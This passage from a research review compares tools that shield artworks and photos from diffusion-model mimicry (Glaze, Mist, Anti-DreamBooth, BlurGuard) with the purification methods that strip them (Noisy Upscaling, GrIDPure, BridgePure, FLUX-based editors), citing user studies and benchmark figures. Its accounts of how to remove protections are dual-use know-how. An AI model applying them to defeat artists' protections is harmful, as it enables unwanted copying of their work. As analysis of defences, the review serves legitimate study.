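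Voters preferred naive mimicry from protected art to mimicry from unprotected art in 9 to 22% of votes on quality, depending on the protection, and in 19 to 31% of votes on style. All three tools therefore helped against a mimic who took no countermeasures. After Noisy Upscaling, these success rates rose to between 39 and 45% for quality and between 42 and 44% for style.

Noisy Upscaling removed most of the protection's effect, but mimicry from protected images kept a small disadvantage against mimicry from unprotected images. Ten artists, ten prompts and five voters give 500 votes for each combination of protection and removal method, so a result of 39% is too far below 50% to be due to chance.

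Hönig and colleagues also report a "Best-of-4" score, which counts only the method that did best with voters for each picture and ranges from 51 to 62%. This selection pushes the score above 50%, because the picture made from unprotected art gets no such choice of four. The score therefore doesn't show that protecting art makes it easier to copy. If all four methods were exactly as good as mimicry from unprotected art and five people voted at random on each picture, each method would average 50% of the vote, but the best of the four would average about 72%.

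The score is still relevant to artists, since a real mimic can try several methods and keep the best picture. But it probably overstates how well that would work, because the same votes determine both the best picture and its score. A fairer test would have one group of people choose the pictures and another group rate them.

### Which artists stayed protected

Across the three tools, Noisy Upscaling's average success rate was 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones. So the objection that removal works only for famous painters, which had some merit against IMPRESS, doesn't hold for this method in general.

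The results for Glaze alone are slightly different, averaging 43.0% for the historical artists and 38.0% for the contemporary ones. The gap is due to one contemporary artist, called A1 in the paper. With A1's Glazed work, the success rate was only 12% for quality and 30% for style. Each rate is based on 50 votes, so 12% means that six votes went to the mimicry from protected art. Chance could explain some of the shortfall in style, but hardly the quality result.

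Glaze can therefore still protect some artists from this attack. But an artist can't easily know in advance whether their work is like A1's, and the other nine artists' results suggest it probably isn't.

The study's voters were not artists, which matters for the dispute with Glaze's makers because Shan and colleagues had already warned that crowd workers miss faults an expert would see. An artist might well notice wrong brushwork in a picture that a voter accepted. But many artists worry about losing customers, most of whom are not trained artists either. The right judges therefore depend on whether the harm is a lost commission or a forgery good enough to fool other painters.

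Second versions of Glaze and Mist came out while the work was under way. VentureBeat reported that Glaze 2.0 processed images 50 to 500% faster than the original. Hönig and colleagues found that removal still worked on Glaze 2.0 and Mist v2, but they tested these versions with only one artist and ran no user study. Their evidence against the newer versions is therefore much weaker than their evidence against the old ones, and is about the same kind that Glaze's makers had offered against IMPRESS.

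### The Glaze Project's reply

The researchers had shared their findings before publication with the Glaze Project, the University of Chicago team behind Glaze. The team thanked them in a public note and confirmed part of the result. In its own tests, Noisy Upscaling significantly affected the protection from Glaze 1 and had some effect on that from Glaze 2.0. The team had first written its own version of the attack, and later acknowledged that the researchers' original code produced better pictures.

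The Glaze team's main technical objection is that the method destroys some of the art along with the protection. The team compares the added noise to a shotgun blast that leaves many small holes in the picture, which the diffusion model fills with guesses. Removing more of the perturbation also removes more of the artist's own pixels, which hold the style that the mimic wants to copy. By this account, the method works best on pictures with flat colours and smooth surfaces, and does the most damage to faces, textured art and high-contrast work.

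This is a drawback because brushwork is as fine as the perturbation, and it might also explain why some artists remain harder to copy.

The user study already accounts for this loss of detail, though. Voters compared the final generated pictures with pictures based on the artist's intact work, so any visible loss would have lowered the score for Noisy Upscaling. On average, the loss restored little of the protection. The objection is stronger for certain kinds of art and for viewers more discerning than the voters.

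The weakness the team describes is the opposite of the one it had found in IMPRESS, which struggled with smooth surfaces. A mimic can use different removers for different artists, and could try IMPRESS++ or DiffPure on textured work that Noisy Upscaling spoils.

The Glaze Project released version 2.1 along with its reply. It said that the changes were short-term adjustments to make the protection more robust against Noisy Upscaling, and that it was planning a stronger update. To support the claim, it published examples using detailed photographs, highly textured art, and art with smoother gradients and flat colours. The effect of the attack still varied a good deal between styles, and tended to be stronger for smooth, clearly coloured pictures and for styles that the base models already know well, such as anime. The team cautioned that no single test could capture everything the attack does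 to Glaze and to the artwork. The examples make an improvement plausible, but without ratings they cannot show how large it is.

### Is imperfect protection worth having?

The two groups agree about Glaze's limits more than the tone of their dispute suggests. On its website, the Glaze Project warns that Glaze is "not a permanent solution" and, citing Radiya-Dixit's group, that a future algorithm could undo the protection on art already posted. It also warns that the tool works less well or not at all for styles already in the base models, and it lists IMPRESS and Noisy Upscaling as known attacks.

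The Glaze Project draws a different conclusion. It compares its tool to spam filters, virus scanners and firewalls, which people find useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. Mimicry harms artists every day, and laws may take years to arrive. A tool that works for a while can prevent some of that harm, and its makers can repair it when it fails. According to the team, most artists understand this and are willing to update the software and treat their pictures again.

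The results for naive mimicry support part of this case. Someone who fine-tunes a model on Glazed pictures without first trying to remove the protection will usually get worse results than with unprotected ones. How much harm this prevents depends on how many mimics try removal, which the user study did not measure. Hönig and colleagues stress that removal is easy, since the methods use freely available models and require little skill.

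The comparison with spam filters fails on one point central to Hönig and colleagues' case. An improved spam filter protects its owner from future messages, and the messages that got through earlier usually do little lasting damage. But re-glazing, like updating Fawkes, does not protect copies that other people have already saved.

Glaze's makers also summarised the paper as arguing that nobody should release tools that might later fail, and that imperfect protection is worse than none. In the final version, from February 2025, Hönig and colleagues make the narrower claim that artists who place false confidence in a tool may end up worse off than artists who have no protection and act cautiously. Artists who post work only because they believe Glaze will keep it safe take a risk they would otherwise have avoided. Those who would have posted it anyway lose little by glazing it first, apart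 from some time and a slight change in how the pictures look.

In practice, it matters what artists believe when they use the tool, and neither side offers data on this. The Glaze Project is open about the risks, but on the same page it tells artists that screenshots, cropping, compression, smoothing and added noise do not break Glaze. Adding noise and then running a ready-made upscaler removed most of the effect of version 1.1, so even if each listed method fails on its own, the list could easily mislead an artist into thinking that simple processing is no threat.

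A protection might also have legal value even if it is technically weak. Shan and colleagues suggest that glazing a picture probably counts as an explicit refusal to let others train on it. They raise as an open question whether removing the perturbation could fall under Section 1201 of US copyright law, which prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. If a court ruled that it does, Glaze could help an artist even against a mimic who knew how to remove it, provided that the artist could find the mimic and prove the removal.

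The current Windows version is Glaze 2.2. Its announcement on the Glaze Project's download site, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, mentions support for Nvidia's newer graphics cards but no change to the protection. The latest change that the site describes as a response to an attack came in version 2.1.

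## Later removers and the protections built to resist them

The diffusion purifiers that researchers took over from work on classifiers suit small pictures, and at high noise levels they distort faces and composition. *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?* (2023) introduced GrIDPure, a version of DiffPure for larger pictures. GrIDPure cuts a picture into overlapping patches of 256 by 256 pixels, the size its diffusion model works at, and purifies each patch with only a little noise. It averages the overlaps and repeats the process several times. Each round mixes the purified picture with the one before it:

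xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − γ) · x̃ᵢ + γ · xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the picture at the start of a round, x̃ᵢ is its purified version, and γ sets how much of the earlier picture to keep. Several light passes are meant to damage fine detail less than one heavy pass would.

In *Fragile by Design*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested GrIDPure on photographs protected with Anti-DreamBooth and three later tools for faces. They purified the photographs, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them with DreamBooth, and measured how closely the generated faces matched the real person. For the one person in their main test, the similarity score was 0.69 without protection and 0.40 with Anti-DreamBooth. GrIDPure raised the protected score to 0.66, DiffPure to 0.61, and a pair of ordinary smoothing filters to 0.55. Against two of the later tools, SimAC and DisDiff, the filters did at least as well as either diffusion purifier, so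 a remover may not need a generative model. GrIDPure also left more flaws in the generated pictures than DiffPure, according to an automatic quality score. Chen and colleagues report the same pattern for other people.

### Learning from before-and-after pairs

DiffPure, GrIDPure and Noisy Upscaling work the same way whichever tool protected the picture, but a remover can also learn what one particular tool does. Anyone can run Glaze or Mist on unprotected pictures, such as old uploads, a friend's photographs or snapshots of paintings, to produce before-and-after pairs. Wang and colleagues built BridgePure to learn from such pairs.

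An ordinary diffusion model learns a route from pure noise to a picture. BridgePure uses a diffusion bridge, which learns a route from one picture to another. For each training pair, the program constructs a random path that starts at the clean image and ends at the protected one:

dxₜ = [f(xₜ, t) + g(t)² · h] dt + g(t) dw

The term f is a fixed drift, g sets the amount of noise, and dw is a small random step. The term h, which ordinary diffusion lacks, steers the path so that it ends at the protected image instead of at noise. A network learns to follow these paths backwards. To clean a new picture, BridgePure starts from the protected image and takes 40 steps towards the clean one, using the protected image as a guide at every step. It therefore has to generate less of the image than DiffPure, which adds noise to the picture first.

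On CIFAR-10, where training on clean images gave 94.0% accuracy, BridgePure with 500 pairs restored accuracy to between 93.3% and 94.1% for seven of nine protections, including the one-pixel shortcut that LE-JCDP often missed. The exceptions were robust error-minimising noise (84.3%) and adversarial poisons (86.8%), where AVATAR did better without any pairs. With 4,000 pairs, accuracy was between 92.9% and 93.9% for all nine. Each BridgePure figure is the best of four settings, so someone without clean test images for comparing the settings might do slightly worse.

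A trainer who has some clean images gains much more by using them to train BridgePure than by adding them to the protected training set. Wang's group averaged 49.3% accuracy across the nine protections when it added 500 clean images to the set, and 91.9% when it trained BridgePure on 500 pairs.

However, the pairs usually have to come from similar pictures. A version trained on CIFAR-100 restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to more than 90% for two protections with simple, regular patterns, but to only 30.2% for robust error-minimising noise.

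For art, Wang and colleagues used the work of one contemporary painter, with his consent. They protected 20 paintings with Glaze 2.1 or Mist, and made pairs from another 5 or 10 of his paintings. They cropped these pairs at random to get 1,000 training examples. Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on the protected paintings produced pictures full of irregular or block-like patterns, but the patterns disappeared when BridgePure cleaned the paintings first. In the published samples, Noisy Upscaling and GrIDPure left visible traces of the protection. PDM-Pure, another diffusion purifier, smoothed away sharp brushstrokes that BridgePure kept.

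If this result holds more widely, it answers the Glaze team's objection that purification destroys the brushwork a mimic wants to copy. It also concerns the version of Glaze that the team adjusted to resist Noisy Upscaling. But the group judged the pictures by eye, without ratings, and tested only one painter's work. That is a narrow test because the success of purification depends strongly on style, as *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) also notes.

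BridgePure trained on Monet's paintings also removed the visible patterns from the contemporary painter's work. A remover might therefore work without any unprotected pictures by the targeted artist, although this evidence also consists of a few samples.

Wang and colleagues suggest that protection services should check who owns a picture before protecting it, and keep some settings secret. They also advise against standalone programs such as Glaze, because the provider can't control who runs them. Choosing at random among several known protections doesn't seem to help. When they mixed five of them on CIFAR-10, a classifier reached 61.6% accuracy even before purification, and BridgePure with 500 pairs raised this to 93.1%.

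Other removers learn from a protection tool's output without using a diffusion bridge. *GLEAN* (2024) reported promising results from a remover trained on Glaze 2.1 output. LightShed, presented at USENIX Security 2025, uses an autoencoder rather than a diffusion model. It trains the autoencoder on pairs of clean and protected images to estimate the perturbation in a protected image, then subtracts the estimate.

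### General image editors as purifiers

By 2026, removing protections no longer required paired images or a purpose-built purifier. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image editors with prompts such as "Denoise this image". An open editor such as FLUX compresses the picture into a latent representation, adds some noise and then removes it, guided by the prompt. DiffPure works similarly, but FLUX is much larger, with 12 billion parameters, and works on the compressed picture instead of the pixels. The researchers also tried GPT-4o, a commercial model whose design OpenAI has not published.

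Half of their eight tests concerned watermarks or ways of tracing copied images. The test most relevant to artists compared FLUX with INSIGHT, a specialised remover from 2024. INSIGHT adjusts the protected picture to match a photograph of it, on the reasoning that a camera, like a human eye, picks up little of the perturbation.

Pleimling and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist, then asked a CLIP classifier to name the style of the generated pictures. Van Gogh was among its top three answers for 1.3% of pictures without purification, 48.2% after INSIGHT and 74.6% after FLUX. He was its first answer for only 4.1%, even after FLUX. The result is stronger evidence that FLUX beat INSIGHT on this measure than that the mimicry was good. The test also used a famous painter and relied on a classifier as judge, two weaknesses that Glaze's makers had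 found in the IMPRESS study.

A user study with only six participants compared GPT-4o with Noisy Upscaling and LightShed. The researchers protected photographs of cats with Mist, purified them, and trained a generator on five at a time. When asked which picture in a pair better showed a cat, participants chose the one based on GPT-4o's output at least 87% of the time. In a separate study with 15 people, participants even preferred GPT-4o's results to pictures based on unprotected photographs.

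The study provides little evidence about removing protection from art. Participants did not rate pictures made from Mist-protected photographs significantly worse than those made from clean ones, even with no purifier, so there was little measurable protection to remove. The preference for GPT-4o probably reflects how good its pictures look. If an editor replaces a dull photograph of a cat with a more attractive one, the generator still learns what a cat looks like. But making a painting more attractive may erase the style that the mimic wanted to copy.

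*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) adapts FLUX for purification. Its remover, EditorClean, was trained on about 2,000 ordinary pictures with added Gaussian noise. Each training example places the noisy picture on the left and the clean one on the right, with an instruction to reproduce the scene without the noise. Training took about four hours on one graphics card and required no protected images. To purify a picture, EditorClean adds a little more noise to it, then fills in the right-hand side.

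The group tested six protections on 2,100 edits, in which a user changes part of a picture with a text prompt. They used FID, which measures the distance between two sets of pictures, to compare edits of the purified pictures with edits of the clean originals. For Mist, the distance was 71.8 without purification, 47.2 after JPEG compression, 38.4 after GrIDPure and 29.9 after EditorClean. IMPRESS increased it to 94.2, which Zhao and colleagues attribute partly to errors that build up as it repeatedly encodes and decodes the picture.

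They attribute EditorClean's success to model mismatch. Protectors optimise their perturbations against one model, typically an early version of Stable Diffusion, and FLUX has a different architecture. If a perturbation fails to mislead a second image generator, that generator can redraw the picture without it, and the remover can then use the clean copy with the original model. An attack on a classifier that fails to transfer to a second classifier still works on the first.

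*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) provides independent evidence that mismatch matters. The researchers protected face images using Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned other models on those images without purifying them. Five older protections still worked to some degree on the closely related version 2.1, but none worked on the larger SDXL.

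Mismatch is probably only part of the explanation. Zhao and colleagues also built a simpler purifier that only retrains Stable Diffusion's encoder to ignore noise. It reduced the distance for Mist to 33.6, most of the reduction EditorClean achieved, without changing the architecture. EditorClean also benefits from added noise and a much larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

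### Hiding the perturbation in coarse or fine detail

Protectors have responded partly by changing which image frequencies the perturbation occupies. Low frequencies are gradual changes such as shading, and high frequencies are edges and fine texture. In natural pictures, high frequencies carry much less energy than low ones. *BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) found that existing protections add too much energy at high frequencies, which makes the perturbations easy to separate from the picture even when people can't see them.

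BlurGuard therefore blurs the perturbation, though not the picture. It divides the image into regions with a segmentation model and chooses a blur strength for each, so that a textured area can hold finer changes than a clear sky. The choice minimises

max over frequency bands of |log(power in the protected image / power in the original)|.

The program then fixes the blur strengths and optimises the perturbation to mislead Stable Diffusion's encoder, with the same frequency measure as a penalty.

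Kim and colleagues tested 80 pictures against seven purifiers, including JPEG compression, Noisy Upscaling, DiffPure and GrIDPure, and scored each picture by its worst result. They also used FID, but in their test a larger distance from edits of the unprotected picture means better protection.

| Protection | Before purification | After the worst purifier |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 202.0 | 92.2 |
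| AdvDM | 255.6 | 98.3 |
| Mist | 233.7 | 91.0 |
| SDS | 189.0 | 91.5 |
| BlurGuard | 116.2 | 107.9 |

BlurGuard kept 92.9% of its score after purification, compared with 38.5% to 48.4% for the others, but it started much lower and its final lead is modest. The purifiers themselves may also have caused some of the remaining distance. A version combining BlurGuard with Mist's objective did better, scoring 137.9 after purification. Because the worst-case score pools all seven purifiers, it doesn't show how BlurGuard performs against light processing and diffusion purification separately.

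Pleimling's watermark tests give some outside support for using low frequencies. A detector still found VINE, a low-frequency watermark, in 88% of the pictures after FLUX edited them. But cropping away 0.7% of each picture reduced this to 7%, because VINE concentrates its pattern near the edges. Surviving an edit is also easier for a watermark, which only has to remain detectable, than for a protection, which must still mislead a model.

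HF-ADB, a variant of Anti-DreamBooth, takes the opposite approach and strengthens the perturbation at high frequencies. Chen and colleagues found that its ripple-like pattern often survived purification but gave little protection. Even before purification, the similarity score was 0.65, close to the 0.69 for unprotected photographs. Combining HF-ADB with the stronger SimAC worked until they applied DiffPure.

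AntiPure also uses high frequencies, but it tries to make the purifier produce a distorted picture. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* that it is very hard to make a perturbation that survives purification and then misleads fine-tuning. The purifier's random noise changes a picture far more than the perturbation does, so the protector cannot control the result precisely enough.

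Yang and colleagues give three reasons why a purifier that works on pixels is hard to attack. It has no encoder to exploit. Its parameters are fixed, so protected images can't corrupt it through training. And at the noise levels removers use, it redraws fine texture but leaves the overall structure alone, so the protector can only disturb the texture. AntiPure alters the high frequencies that the purifier predicts in each small patch. It also makes the purifier's output depend less on the noise level it is given, which interferes with its estimate of how much noise to remove.

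AntiPure's developers report that it distorts the final generated pictures more than earlier protections do, but they present it as a simple way to diagnose purifiers' weaknesses. The protector needs access to a purifier's parameters to compute the perturbation, and a remover may choose a different purifier later. The independent 2026 comparisons by Zhao's and Park's groups included neither AntiPure nor BlurGuard.

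### Training against purification

Park and colleagues trained a diffusion model to generate protective perturbations with a budget of 12/255, and included purification in the training. The model needs training only once and then protects a picture in about a second, whereas most earlier tools optimise a new perturbation for every picture.

Its objective concerns the denoiser's residual, the difference between the noise it predicts and the true noise. Fine-tuning adjusts the denoiser to make this residual smaller. With r for the protected picture's residual and r* for that of a fixed target picture, the training minimises

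−⟨r, r*⟩ / ‖r*‖,

which pushes the residuals of all protected pictures in the same direction. A mimic's model then learns to correct the same error in every training picture, and it carries this correction into new pictures, where it does harm. During part of the training, the program randomly compresses, resizes or adds noise to the protected picture before computing this objective. It therefore learns perturbations that survive such processing.

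The table compares this model with MetaCloak, an older protection also designed to withstand random changes to the picture, but which takes almost 28 minutes per image. The face score combines how often a face appears with how closely it matches the real person, and the art score measures similarity to the artist's style. Lower scores mean better protection.

| Processing before fine-tuning | Faces: unprotected | Faces: MetaCloak | Faces: Park and colleagues | Art: unprotected | Art: MetaCloak | Art: Park and colleagues |
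|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.321 | 0.070 | 0.414 | 0.348 | 0.145 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.420 | 0.338 | 0.123 | 0.398 | 0.393 | 0.280 |
| Resizing to half | 0.415 | 0.339 | 0.176 | 0.375 | 0.315 | 0.278 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.400 | 0.323 | 0.165 | 0.387 | 0.323 | 0.260 |
| Noisy Upscaling | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.411 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.400 |
| FLUX | 0.389 | 0.376 | 0.373 | 0.362 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

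The new protection is a clear improvement against light processing. It keeps about 88% of its effect on faces after JPEG compression, but only about 44% on art. It also withstands blurring, which was not part of its training. Noisy Upscaling and FLUX remove almost all of its effect. In a test with ten people and ten artists, the scores for protected and unprotected pictures differ by at most 0.016.

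This also provides independent evidence about the removers. Noisy Upscaling still works against a protection released more than two years after it, and FLUX removes protection from the work of several artists, which Pleimling's tests on Van Gogh and cats could not show.

Park and colleagues suggest adding generative purifiers to the training, since the protector would do the extra work only once. They leave open whether the resulting protection would survive. Pleimling's group had already tried something similar with UnGANable, a tool that protects faces from editing. They took 17 protected pictures that their method had cleaned and recomputed the perturbations, running an SDXL denoiser after every optimisation step. The new protection survived purification on only 17% of the pictures, or about three. The optimisation stopped improving after four steps, perhaps because each round of denoising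 erased the progress of the step before it. This makes the experiment a weak test of Park's proposal, which would use the purified result to train the protection without starting each step from it.
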